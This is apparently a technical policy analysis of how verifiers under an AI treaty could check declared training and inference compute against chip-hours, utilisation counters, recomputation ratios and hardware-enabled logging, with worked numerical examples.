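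Hardware failures make the chips repeat whole training steps. The developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals, and after a failure the run goes back to the last copy. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has about one failure every 30 minutes. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would have one every five hours. If every failure stops the run and the developer saves once an hour, each failure loses half an hour of work on average, and the chips execute about 11% more operations than the run requires. Saving every ten minutes would reduce this to less than 2%. Restarting also adds chip-hours, but hardly any operations.

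If the developer goes back to an earlier step and then changes the data, perhaps because the later steps had damaged the model, the chips don't repeat those later steps. They are then an abandoned branch of the run, and the operator should declare them separately.

Discarded rollouts in reinforcement learning are harder to classify. If the developer generates ten and trains on the best one, the other nine belong in the required operations, because the developer could not have picked the best without them and the chips calculated each only once. Rollouts that the system abandons halfway, for instance because the weights have changed, are wasted.

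Whether an operation counts as required depends partly on what the operator declares. If the declaration covers only the finished text, the guesses that speculative decoding discards count as excess work. If it also covers the method, the small model that makes the guesses and the acceptance rate, the verifier can calculate the work spent on discarded guesses in advance, like any other part of the job.

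### Does HFU equal MFU in inference?

Baker and colleagues state that HFU equals MFU "by default" in inference. Inference has no backward pass, so the chips don't need to store activations for it or recompute them. The statement is correct for a single prompt that goes through the model without interruption.

It is much less convincing for a commercial service with many users. Speculative decoding and lost caches both raise hardware operations above model operations, with ratios of 1.67 and 5.5 in the examples above. These ratios are illustrations, and a well-run service would probably lose few caches, but nothing in the design of inference keeps the ratio near one. If the remaining 5.8 × 10^24 operations in the example operator's declaration were all inference with a ratio of 1.67, the chips would execute 3.9 × 10^24 operations beyond those declared. A verifier who had assumed a ratio of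 one would see enough unexplained work for almost four training runs at the draft treaty's prohibition level.

In training, by contrast, the ratio is at least predictable from the memory settings. Baker and colleagues warn that forcing operators to keep HFU equal to MFU would make training substantially less efficient. This is probably right for exact equality, since the example model would need 142 GB per chip for activations alone. But the results of Korthikanti and colleagues suggest that limiting the ratio to a few percent above one would reduce efficiency much less.

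### When recomputation is not enough

Suppose an entry in the sort of register that Scher and Thiergart describe lists a training run of 10^25 operations, but the verifier estimates that the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputation that repeats the forward pass once would explain only part of the difference, because it brings the total to 1.33 × 10^25 and leaves about 1.7 × 10^24 operations unexplained.

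The missing factor is 1.5 divided by 4/3, or 1.125. Several honest explanations are about the right size:

- The operator used the simple 6ND formula and left out attention. With the example model's hidden size, sequences of about 25,000 tokens would add the missing 12.5%, even if the software skipped unused pairs.
- Failures forced the chips to repeat steps. Hourly saves on a cluster of 10,000 chips would add about 11%.
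- Memory was so short that the chips rebuilt some activations twice. Repeating half of the forward pass a second time would close the gap exactly.
- The verifier overestimated what the chips executed.

Undeclared work could also explain the difference. The verifier can check each legitimate explanation against a different record: the sequence lengths in the training data, the log of failures and restarts, or the memory settings in the code. If none of them accounts for the difference, the verifier should not accept "recomputation" as a general label for what remains unexplained.

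### How existing rules treat repeated operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude "recomputation of activations to save memory" from a model's training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of large AI companies, also excludes it, on the grounds that the additional operations recompute information the chips could have stored and do not make the resulting model more capable.

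That is a good argument for a rule that uses computation as a sign of capability. Two developers could train identical models, one on chips with plenty of memory and the other on chips with little, and it would be odd to regulate only the second. The choice of whether to count recomputation affects models that require between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, because full recomputation would push their hardware operations over the EU threshold while their model operations stay below it.

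The exclusion is easy to apply when a provider calculates from the model's architecture, because 6ND never includes repeated work. It is less clear for hardware-based estimates, because the Commission does not specify whether "GPU utilisation" in its hardware formula means MFU or HFU. Erben and colleagues define utilisation by the number of tokens processed, which leaves out recomputation. A provider that used HFU for the example run would report 3.36 × 10^25 operations instead of 2.52 × 10^25. The error is 25% of the reported figure, which would be within the Commission's 30% margin.

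The Forum's hardware-based method has a bigger problem, because it counts both the recomputation that the brief excludes and the time when the arithmetic circuits were idle. As the brief describes it, developers multiply chip-days by the chip's peak rate, with no allowance for utilisation. For 73 days on the example cluster, this gives 6.3 × 10^25 operations.

Taken literally, Casper and colleagues' rule that all of a project's computation counts would include recomputation, since the chips executed it. They also point out that the Forum represents the industry's interests, but the industry's position on this question seems reasonable, because counting recomputation would favor whoever could buy more memory.

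Other rules leave more room for interpretation. California's wording does not distinguish between first and repeated calculations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a law firm's summary of a January 2025 export rule, describes a definition of "operations" that covers later training such as fine-tuning but not the collection and curation of data. That definition settles which stages count, but not how many times to count an operation repeated within a stage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that counting operations still involves technical ambiguities.

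A treaty would have to state explicitly whether recomputed operations count toward its limit. Under a prohibition at 10^24 operations, a run with 8 × 10^23 model operations and full recomputation would be legal if only model operations counted. Including the repeated operations would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^24, which is over the limit. If the limit applies only to model operations, the operator still has to declare the repeated ones separately, because the verifier's instruments respond to both.

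## Three ways to account for chip use

Baker and colleagues describe three ways a verifier can compare declared and actual chip use. Option A converts the declared operations into the chip-hours they should have taken and compares these with the chip-hours actually used. Option B estimates the hardware operations from measurements and works out how many of them the declared work accounts for. Option C checks whether data from each chip's sensors shows the physical signature of a declared workload. All three need a separate check, such as re-execution, that the declared work took place.

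To simplify the arithmetic for A and B, we leave out the example operator's inference and smaller jobs for now and assume that the training run, with its 2.52 × 10^25 model operations, kept all 10,000 chips in use for the full 90 days. Its MFU is then 32%, and full recomputation makes its HFU 43%.

### Option A: chip-hours

The verifier counts the hours for which chips were active and calculates

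explained chip-hours = declared model operations / (peak rate per hour × assumed MFU).

The assumed MFU is the verifier's estimate of how efficiently a competent operator would have run the work. At 50%, the formula gives

2.52 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 1.4 × 10^7 chip-hours,

which is 65% of the 2.16 × 10^7 that the cluster accumulated. An assumed MFU of 40% explains 81%, and the true 32% explains everything.

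The peak rate is also an estimate. A manufacturer might collude with an operator from the same country, so Baker and colleagues would compare the chips with known reference chips, or take some apart layer by layer and scan them. Overestimating the peak rate has the same effect as overestimating MFU, since the formula multiplies the two.

Runs that mix numerical formats have no single peak rate. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study of Nvidia's own clusters, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate an effective peak by dividing the total number of operations by the total time they would take if each format ran at its own peak. If half the operations are 8-bit, with a peak of 2 × 10^15 per second, and half are 16-bit, with a peak of 10^15, the effective peak is 1.33 × 10^15. A verifier who used the 16-bit peak for the whole run would attribute a third too many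 chip-hours to it.

### Option B: hardware operations

Here the verifier estimates how many operations the chips executed, for instance from their power draw and the energy per operation, and compares the result with

explained hardware operations = declared model operations × allowed ratio of HFU to MFU.

If the estimate of 3.36 × 10^25 operations is exactly right and the verifier allows no recomputation (a ratio of 1), the declared use accounts for 75% of the operations and leaves 8.4 × 10^24 unexplained. It accounts for all of them if the verifier allows one full repeat of the forward pass (a ratio of 4/3).

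| Assumption | Explained | Unexplained | Largest hidden workload this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, MFU of 50% | 65% | 7.6 × 10^6 chip-hours | 1.4 × 10^25 operations |
| A, MFU of 40% | 81% | 4.1 × 10^6 chip-hours | 5.9 × 10^24 operations |
| A, MFU of 32% | 100% | None | None |
| B, ratio of 1 | 75% | 8.4 × 10^24 operations | 8.4 × 10^24 operations |
| B, ratio of 4/3 | 100% | None | None |

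For option A, the last column assumes that the hidden work would run at the assumed MFU.

Each option avoids a difficulty that the other has. Option B does not need to account for idle arithmetic circuits, because a chip waiting for data executes no operations that the operator would have to explain. Option A does not need a separate allowance for recomputation, because time spent on repeated work already lowers the MFU. Chip-hours are also much easier to count than operations.

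### Which errors hide work and which accuse the honest

Assuming an MFU of 50% makes 7.6 million of the example operator's chip-hours appear unaccounted for, even though the operator is honest. That would be enough for a training run above the EU threshold.

The opposite error, assuming too low an MFU, is worse for the verifier. If the operator finishes the same run in 73 days at an MFU of 40%, but the verifier assumes 32%, the declaration appears to explain all 90 days. The operator then has 17 days for undeclared work, enough for 5.9 × 10^24 operations at the same MFU. Option B has a similar weakness. If the verifier allows a ratio of 4/3 and the operator uses selective recomputation, which repeats only 1.4% of the work, the operator can run about 8 × 10^24 undeclared operations within that allowance.

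A cautious verifier therefore assumes a high MFU in option A. In option B, it estimates the total on the high side and allows a ratio close to 1. Baker and colleagues recommend these choices but acknowledge that honest operators may then be unable to account for their own chips.

How cautious the verifier can be without failing an honest operator depends on the size of run that the rule prohibits. In option A, the largest workload that could remain hidden is the cluster's capacity times the assumed MFU, minus the declared operations. In the example, this stays below 10^25 operations if the verifier assumes an MFU of no more than 45%. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations, the size that the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would prohibit, the verifier could assume no more than about 34%, which is barely above the true value. Option B would need similar precision, because 10^24 is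 only 3% of the operations the chips executed.

### Why the cautious assumptions conflict in training

Baker and colleagues point out that, for training, the most cautious assumptions of the two options are inconsistent with each other. Option A assumes that the operator trains as efficiently as possible, and an efficient operator usually saves memory by recomputing some activations. Option B, with a ratio of 1, assumes that the operator recomputes nothing.

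An operator that tried to satisfy option B by switching off recomputation might have to spread the model over more chips, which would spend more time exchanging data. If this reduced the example run's MFU to 25%, the run would take 117 days instead of 90, and option A, still calculated with an MFU of 50%, would account for only half of the chip-hours.

The conflict is probably smaller than it sounds. Selective recomputation repeats very little work, and Korthikanti and colleagues found it more efficient than full recomputation. A verifier could therefore limit repeated work to a few percent and still expect good efficiency. Some operators may not need even that allowance. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open-weight language model, states that pretraining (the main training run) required no activation recomputation, although reinforcement learning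 on long texts used it in full. Beam's pretraining would satisfy option B at a ratio of about 1, apart from steps repeated after failures, but would do badly under option A.

### How efficient training is in practice

Recent measurements of MFU are well below the level of around 50% that Baker and colleagues call common in training. Beam's pretraining had a steady MFU of 21%, or 18% averaged over all executed steps, including the slow ones after restarts. Pedersen and colleagues report an average training MFU of about 20% over two weeks on a collection of Nvidia's internal clusters. They would consider 35–50% healthy there. Only about a fifth of the workloads on these clusters reported an MFU.

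Pedersen and colleagues also examined 608 training jobs that one research group ran on H100 chips in August and September 2025. The average MFU was 25%, but it varied widely and did not consistently fall as jobs used more chips. Jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, while those on 5,888 chips averaged less than 14%.

The last column below shows how much of each workload's chip time option A would explain if the verifier assumed 50%:

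| Workload | MFU | Explained at an assumed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues: 530-billion-parameter model, selective recomputation | 54.2% | 108% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: average of 608 jobs | 25.1% | 50% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: jobs on 5,888 chips | 13.6% | 27% |
| Reflection: pretraining, steady | 21% | 42% |
| Reflection: pretraining, all executed steps | 18% | 36% |
| Reflection: later training, 32,000-token context | 13.7% | 27% |
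| Reflection: later training, 512,000-token context | 7.7% | 15% |

These figures show that an honest operator can be far below 50%, even in an expensive run on thousands of new chips. They do not show that 50% is unattainable, since Nvidia's jobs included untuned experiments and a company that had to comply with a treaty might try harder.

One reason is that Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains why this tends to lower MFU. Adding experts increases the memory and number of chips required but not the arithmetic per token, so the chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging data. A larger dense model also needs more chips, but its arithmetic per token increases too, so communication does not take up a growing share of the time.

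Reflection's figures also depend on how it counts operations. It uses six per active parameter and token and leaves out attention, which made up only about 2% of the total in pretraining. Attention's share is probably larger at a context of 512,000 tokens, so part of the fall to 7.7% may come from the formula rather than from slower chips. In option A, the omission cancels out if the verifier also leaves attention out of the declared operations. A verifier who included attention but used Reflection's MFU would overestimate the chip-hours used for the declared work.

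Some reported figures are wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips that reported an MFU of 54.27% and seemed to be among the most efficient on the clusters. The software counted operations as if the model's experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed the vectors to 512. With the correct operation count, the MFU was 18.45%. If a verifier had used the original figure as a benchmark for similar jobs, honest operators could have explained only about a third of their chip-hours. The same mistake in a declaration would make the declared work seem to need about three times as many chip-hours as it did.

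### Time lost to failures

MFU normally describes periods when the training software is running, but option A has to explain every active chip-hour. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of how to choose the design of mixture-of-experts models, treats the chip-hours of a run as proportional to

model operations / (MFU × goodput),

where goodput is the share of time that goes into useful progress. The formula of Baker and colleagues has no separate term for goodput, so their assumed MFU has to be an average that includes interruptions. In the example, an MFU of 40% while the run is making progress and a goodput of 81% would give the 32% average over 90 days.

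Beam's pretraining had a goodput of 77% over 21.9 days. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times. It typically took about ten minutes to complete the first new step and another 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal efficiency. For 1.7 days, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, which an operator under a treaty would have to declare separately.

Putting these numbers into option A gives a more realistic test than MFU alone. Training a model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 6,144 chips accumulated 3.2 million chip-hours, and Reflection gives their peak rate as 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. The average MFU over the whole period was about 13%, close to the 14% obtained by multiplying 18% by the goodput. A verifier who assumed an MFU of 50% could account for only 26% of the chip-hours, and one who used the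 correct steady figure of 21% could account for only 61%.

Goodput can also change during a run. When Reflection relaunched the run with a set of fixes for the last fifth of the training steps, goodput rose from 73% to 92%. A verifier who applied the 73% figure to the whole run would overestimate the chip-hours needed for those last steps by about a quarter, and the operator could hide undeclared work in the difference.

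Spare chips also complicate the count. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for its main jobs and kept the other eight as spares, which could run lower-priority work. If all 6,144 pretraining chips were arranged this way, their racks held another 768 spares. An operator would have to account for those too, although they contributed to the training run only if another chip failed.

### The missing benchmark for inference

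All the measured figures above are for training. A verifier has much less information about inference. Baker and colleagues give a range of below 1% to around 90% for AI workloads in general, and the same model can be at either end of it, depending on how many users the operator serves together and how long their prompts are.

An error of a few percentage points in the assumed MFU can then have a large effect. Suppose the operator of another cluster of 10,000 chips declares only inference, totaling 5.8 × 10^24 operations over 90 days. At an assumed MFU of 10%, this inference would account for 75% of the cluster's chip-hours. If the operator actually achieved 20%, the inference would need only half of that time. The other half would be enough for a hidden training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations at an MFU of 40%.

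The problem extends to training, because reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, or about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as for pretraining. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated text for every chip that trained the model, so about four-fifths of the chips were doing inference. Option A would need an inference benchmark to account for their time.

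### How to avoid false accusations, and at what cost

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume an MFU that operators can achieve in practice, not an ideal one. It could estimate this from public and private data on similar workloads and clusters, or by modeling the workload in detail. If the verifier assumed 36% for the example run, the run would account for 90% of the chip-hours, leaving room for a hidden workload of 2.8 × 10^24 operations. That is much less room than an assumed MFU of 50% would leave, but still too much for a strict treaty.

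The drawback is that an operator could gain hidden capacity by finding a faster method than the verifier thought possible. Baker and colleagues hope physical signatures would help, since a new algorithm might also produce an unexpected pattern in power draw or data traffic.

No single assumed MFU would work for every operator. If the verifier lowered its assumption to about 13%, Beam's average over the whole period, so that Beam's developer could pass, an operator that could reach 32% could declare 90 days of work and finish it in under 37, leaving enough time for about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The verifier therefore has to set the assumed MFU separately for each workload, taking into account the model's design, context length and cluster size.

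A second remedy is to help operators reach the assumed efficiency, which would sometimes be easy. Pedersen and colleagues found that a training run on 256 chips was slow because someone had left a debugging option on; turning it off made the chips about 2.5 times as busy. An honest operator who made the same mistake would look very suspicious under option A, but an engineer could fix it quickly.

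Baker and colleagues acknowledge that larger improvements would amount to technology transfer. They think payment could make this acceptable, and that the possible gains are limited because training already commonly reaches half of the theoretical maximum. The newer figures weaken the argument that gains are limited. An operator that went from 21% to 50% could train more than twice as much on the same chips, which would work against a treaty meant to slow AI development.

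Under option B, the parties could agree on a limit for recomputation. A limit of exactly 1 would make training less efficient, so they might choose 1.05, which would allow selective recomputation and leave some operations spare. For the example run, the spare operations would total about 9 × 10^23, just below the draft treaty's prohibition level. But this allowance grows with the declared work, so a run twice as large would leave the operator enough spare operations for a prohibited run. The parties would then have to lower the limit or check the operator's memory settings as well.

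### What totals cannot show

Even a perfect match of totals doesn't show whether the declared work was permitted. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, lists some rules that the United States and China might agree on: keeping their models' written reasoning readable to supervisors, reporting AI systems during and after training, deploying only approved systems, and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects that checking only aggregates, such as a model's total training computation or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to guard against covert development or deployment, because these figures provide little information about compliance with such rules.

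Cankaya therefore wants the verifier to have evidence that identifies every workload, down to the individual forward pass. The hardest violation to detect in this threat model is using an approved model for a banned purpose. A total operation count can't reveal this, because a forbidden request can require exactly as many operations as a permitted one.

The argument for totals is that they limit what could have happened outside the declaration, as in the argument about leftover chip-hours that Scher and Thiergart describe. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors that check what AI chips do, applies the same idea to a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some threshold. The developer would show that none of its verified workloads contributed to training such a model and that their operations add up to the capacity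 of its data centres. If the operations literally had to equal capacity, this would never work, because the example run's model operations add up to only 32% of capacity. The developer would need something like option A or B to explain the rest.

Evidence about individual workloads has the opposite gap. A complete record of a thousand permitted workloads does not prove that no others ran. Cankaya recognises this and includes resource accounting among the additional defences against evasion. Baker and colleagues treat the compliance of declared work as a separate goal that needs its own checks. The objection is therefore valid against a regime that checks only totals, which neither side proposes.

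Some rules apply to the total itself. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses a possible condition on US chip exports that would cap how much computation a foreign cloud provider may sell to certain customers. The provider would use the same hardware-based formula as the European Commission, with a default utilisation if it had no measurement. For the example cluster, a default of 50% would give 3.9 × 10^25 operations and a default of 20% would give 1.6 × 10^25, while the true figure is 2.52 × 10^25. A default that is too low would hide a violation. Customers could also evade the cap by dividing their work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald want the providers to share information.

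A total's usefulness for checking other rules depends on how much computation a violation takes. If 5% of the example cluster's chip-hours remain unexplained, they are enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^24 operations at an MFU of 40%. This is less than a sixth of the EU threshold but above the limit in the draft treaty. With the same chip-hours, the 280-billion-parameter model could process about 700 billion tokens, even at an MFU of 10%. In discussing export controls, Avellar and Grunewald write that some of the most concerning uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computation.

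Scher and Thiergart describe a restriction on large training runs that does not require the verifier to know the chips' MFU or recomputation ratio. If the verifier limits how much data a small group of chips can exchange with the outside, those chips cannot usefully take part in a much larger parallel training run. They could still run inference, so the verifier would need other evidence to find out what they were used for.

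## What utilisation figures and chip counters measure

Option B needs an estimate of how many operations the chips executed. The accelerator activity readings that data centres routinely log are shares of time, shares of clock cycles or amounts of data. To convert these readings into an operation count, a verifier needs further information about the chip and the program it ran.

### GPU utilisation

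The most familiar reading is "GPU utilisation", which appears in nvidia-smi, a command-line tool included with Nvidia's driver. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), for the software library behind the tool, defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running. A kernel is a program that runs on the chip, often for a single step such as one matrix multiplication. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the GPU model. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* returns the same number, so developers may also have it in their training logs.

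Utilisation under this definition does not depend on how much of the chip the kernel uses. A GPU contains many nearly identical processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Suppose each chip in the example cluster has 125 of them. A kernel that runs continuously on one unit gives a utilisation of 100%, even if the other 124 are idle.

A kernel can also occupy the whole chip while doing little arithmetic. In single-user decode, a kernel is running nearly all the time, but the chip spends most of that time fetching weights and performs about 0.3% of the operations it could. If all 10,000 chips did this for 90 days, they would execute about 2.3 × 10^23 operations. The example training run could show the same utilisation, close to 100%, while executing more than 140 times as many operations (3.36 × 10^25). Utilisation readings therefore help to count active chip-hours in option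 A but are nearly useless for option B.

### More detailed readings

Many data centres also run Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which reads counters built into the chip. The table combines the definitions in Nvidia's *Profiling*, a page of the DCGM documentation, with the other common readings:

| Reading | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which at least one kernel runs | How much of the chip the kernel uses |
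| Processing-unit activity | Share of time in which a unit has at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all units | Whether the threads are calculating or waiting |
| Matrix-unit activity | Share of cycles in which the circuits for matrix products are active | How many operations they perform per cycle |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moves to or from the chip's main memory | What the chip does with the data |
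| Link traffic | Bytes per second to and from other chips or the host computer | Whether the traffic was steady or came in bursts |
| Clock frequency | Cycles per second | Whether the circuits did anything in a cycle |
| Instruction counts | Number of instructions of each type | Which results the workload needed |

Processing-unit activity accounts for small kernels that occupy only some of the units. In Nvidia's example, activity is 20% whether a kernel runs all the time on a fifth of the units or uses every unit for a fifth of the time. But threads waiting for memory count as active, so decode can still score highly. Nvidia considers a value of at least 80% necessary, but not sufficient, for using the chip effectively.

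Matrix-unit activity is the closest of these readings to an operation rate, because the matrix units do nearly all of a language model's arithmetic. A value of 20% could mean that a fifth of the units were busy all the time or that all of them were busy a fifth of the time. The total number of active cycles is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't affect an operation count. The reading leaves out arithmetic on the chip's other circuits. Nvidia provides separate readings for 16-, 32- and 64-bit operations on those circuits, which a verifier would also need to account for scientific simulations as well as AI.

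Memory and link readings give little information about the amount of arithmetic. In practice, memory activity reaches at most about 80%. Link readings are averages, so sending a gigabyte in one burst within a second gives the same reading as spreading it over that whole second.

### From active cycles to operations

The conversion is simple:

operations = active cycles per unit × number of units × operations per active cycle

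The active cycles are the activity share times the clock frequency times the duration. If a chip in the example cluster performs 4,000 16-bit operations per unit and cycle, and its clock runs at 2 billion cycles per second (2 GHz), its 125 units reach the assumed peak rate of 10^15 operations per second. Here is what a matrix-unit activity of 40% would then mean:

| Format | Clock | Operations per second |
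|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 GHz | 4.0 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 GHz | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| 8-bit | 2 GHz | 8.0 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit, skipping half the multiplications | 2 GHz | 4.0 × 10^14, or 8.0 × 10^14 if the analyst also counts the skipped ones |

The activity share is the only factor that comes from the activity counter. The verifier has to get the others elsewhere:

- **Clock frequency.** Chips slow down when they get hot or reach a power limit, so the verifier needs a record of the actual clock over the whole period. If the example cluster averaged 1.6 GHz, its matrix units would have to be active for 54% of cycles to execute 3.36 × 10^25 operations. A verifier who assumed 2 GHz would calculate 4.2 × 10^25.
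- **Number of units.** The manufacturer states this, but the operator can divide a chip into partitions that leave some units out.
- **Operations per active cycle.** This depends on the format and on the exact instruction, so the verifier needs the program or a count of instructions by type. Mistaking an 8-bit run for a 16-bit one would halve the estimate.
- **Treatment of zeros.** The verifier has to treat skipped multiplications in the same way when counting the declared work.

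Two test runs in Nvidia's documentation show how large the remaining errors can be. In both, a test program ran a steady load of 16-bit matrix products on an A100 chip. The first run used the whole chip, with 108 units. Matrix-unit activity was 93%, and the program performed about 2.53 × 10^14 operations per second. The second run split the chip into two partitions of 42 units each. Activity for the chip as a whole was about 82%, and the partitions together performed about 2.16 × 10^14 operations per second.

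Scaling the first result down to the activity in the second gives 2.22 × 10^14, which is about 3% too high. This error combines two larger differences that partly cancel out. The second figure is a percentage of 98 units, because partitioning makes the other ten unavailable. Each fully active unit also performed about 7% more operations per second than in the first test, probably because the clock ran faster with fewer units drawing power. For the example cluster, a 3% error is about 10^24 operations, which is the draft treaty's prohibition level.

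A verifier could reduce such errors by running test loads of known size on the operator's chips, in every relevant format and at several clock speeds. This would work best for programs that use the same instructions as the test loads.

A verifier may also not know which counter to read. Nvidia's *Profiling Guide*, the manual for Nsight Compute, lists a "tensor core" pipeline and a "tensor" pipeline, and warns that they are different. A user on Nvidia's developer forum was puzzled by a program that contained only instructions for the "tensor core" pipeline but showed heavy activity on the "tensor" pipeline. A verifier who added the two readings might count some work twice.

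### Counting instructions

Nvidia's Nsight Compute is a profiler, which developers use to find out why a kernel is slow. It can count each type of instruction a kernel executes, which would let a verifier determine the numerical format. AMD has a similar tool that also converts instruction counts into operation counts.

AMD's *Pipeline metrics* explains the conversion for the chip's vector units, which handle most arithmetic outside matrix products. Each instruction applies the same operation to at least 64 pairs of numbers. A multiply–add counts as two operations, so one such instruction adds 128 to the total, even if the program has switched off all 64 positions and the instruction calculates nothing. An instruction that adds two pairs of numbers at each position counts as a single addition there, so the tool records half the operations. Integer instructions always count as one operation,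 even a multiply–add. A manufacturer's tool can therefore report more or fewer operations than the chip performed, though these conventions should have little effect on the total for a language model.

AMD also warns that some of its theoretical maximum rates assume the highest possible clock speed, which may be unrealistic. A percentage of such a maximum can therefore make a chip look less busy than it was. A verifier can multiply the percentage by the same maximum to recover the actual rate. This correction does not work for Nvidia's matrix-unit activity, which is a share of cycles rather than operations.

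### What a perfect counter would leave open

If every chip in the example cluster had a flawless operation counter, the counters would add up to 3.36 × 10^25 operations. The total would be about the same if the operator used selective recomputation and then used the operations it saved on an undeclared second model.

The counters can't distinguish recomputation from work on an undeclared model because the arithmetic is the same. A matrix product that the chip repeats to save memory uses the same instructions as the original, and so does a matrix product for a different model. The counters also record operations on padding or discarded tokens like any others. Nvidia states that DCGM's readings do not identify the kernel or instruction that caused a value. A profiler lists kernels separately, but declared and undeclared models can use the same general-purpose kernel for matrix products.

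A perfect counter therefore gives the verifier HFU but not MFU. This would still be a large improvement, because the verifier could concentrate on the ratio between them.

### Sampling, overhead and incompatible counters

Even an honest operator's logs can miss activity, because counters are read at intervals. DCGM takes a reading every second by default and at most ten per second. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, which describes monitoring software for computing clusters, gives a default interval of ten seconds. Each GPU utilisation figure covers at most the last second, so a log with one figure every ten seconds covers no more than a tenth of the time. For steady work over 90 days, the resulting error would be tiny, because each chip would produce more than 770,000 readings. A verifier who doubts the operator's honesty would want continuous averages or sampling times that the operator cannot predict.

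Chips also can't always run all their counters at once. On Nvidia's V100, DCGM cannot read processing-unit activity at the same time as matrix-unit activity. On the newer T4 it can, but it has to read the 64-bit and 16-bit circuits separately. DCGM therefore switches between groups of counters and estimates each value from samples. If the user requests readings too often, DCGM can return zeros, which an inexperienced verifier might mistake for an idle chip.

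Gaps in the record can be legitimate too. DCGM and the Nsight Compute profiler need the same counters, so developers have to pause DCGM while they use the profiler. During the pause, DCGM records blank values for every GPU it monitors on that server. The operator would have to log and explain each pause.

Nsight Compute gives more detail but disturbs the work much more. The chip can collect only a few hardware counts in one pass, so the tool reruns the kernel, restoring the memory contents each time, until it has collected all the counts. A kernel that needs five passes executes its operations five times. By default, the tool also fixes the clock speed, empties the chip's caches between passes and runs normally overlapping kernels one after another. The measured speeds therefore differ from those in normal operation, although the number of operations per pass should be about the same. The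 tool is suitable for examining a few sample steps during re-execution, but not for monitoring 10,000 chips for 90 days.

### Who controls the readings

Every reading above passes through equipment that the operator controls, so its reliability depends on the operator's honesty. Omnia collects its data from the GPU driver on each server, which the operator installs. Reading the counters requires administrator rights, which the operator also holds. The driver relies on firmware, the manufacturer's software inside the chip, and on the chip itself. A verifier from a rival state may not trust the manufacturer either.

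Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs for counting operations on chips. Reusing the counters that chips already have is the cheapest design, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile operator. Manufacturers designed these counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Ansari would use this design for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and would want stronger hardware for international agreements.

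*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one improvement, in which the chip signs its readings. A security module on the chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys and shares the public one with the verifier in advance. The chip then collects readings, such as the number of clock cycles, in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, and the module signs them with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to check that the readings came from that chip and that nobody changed them after signing.

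A signature does not show that the reading was correct. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a security module that correctly processes false input can still produce a false result, so designers also have to protect the path from the counters to the trusted environment. They add that an operator could split its work among several sites, in which case the verifier would need signed readings from all of them.

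*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that researchers sometimes find serious vulnerabilities in trusted environments that can be exploited without physical access, and that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. In April 2025, that version worked only within a single server. The operator can also run work outside a trusted environment. The environment can help confirm what ran inside it, but the verifier still has to find out whether the chips did anything else.

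### Counting operations across linked chips

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious system that would add a small, openly documented processor to each accelerator and enclose both in packaging that reveals tampering. In the version they consider most robust, this processor is part of an "interlock", a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. A modified network card could serve as the interlock for existing chips.

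Interlocks could count the operations behind a model trained on many chips, but a single running total passed between chips would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns the result with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips together performed only 3,000.

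Each interlock therefore keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip:

1. The operator switches the chip off and on again to erase stored data, and the interlock starts a new session with its count at zero.
2. The interlock updates its own entry as its chip performs operations.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that were missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

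In the example, A's final log records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. The sum is an upper limit on the operations that could have contributed to the data, except possibly for work whose results no chip ever sent. At 28 bytes per entry, a log for the example cluster would be about 280 kilobytes. For a million chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes, which they consider insignificant compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange.

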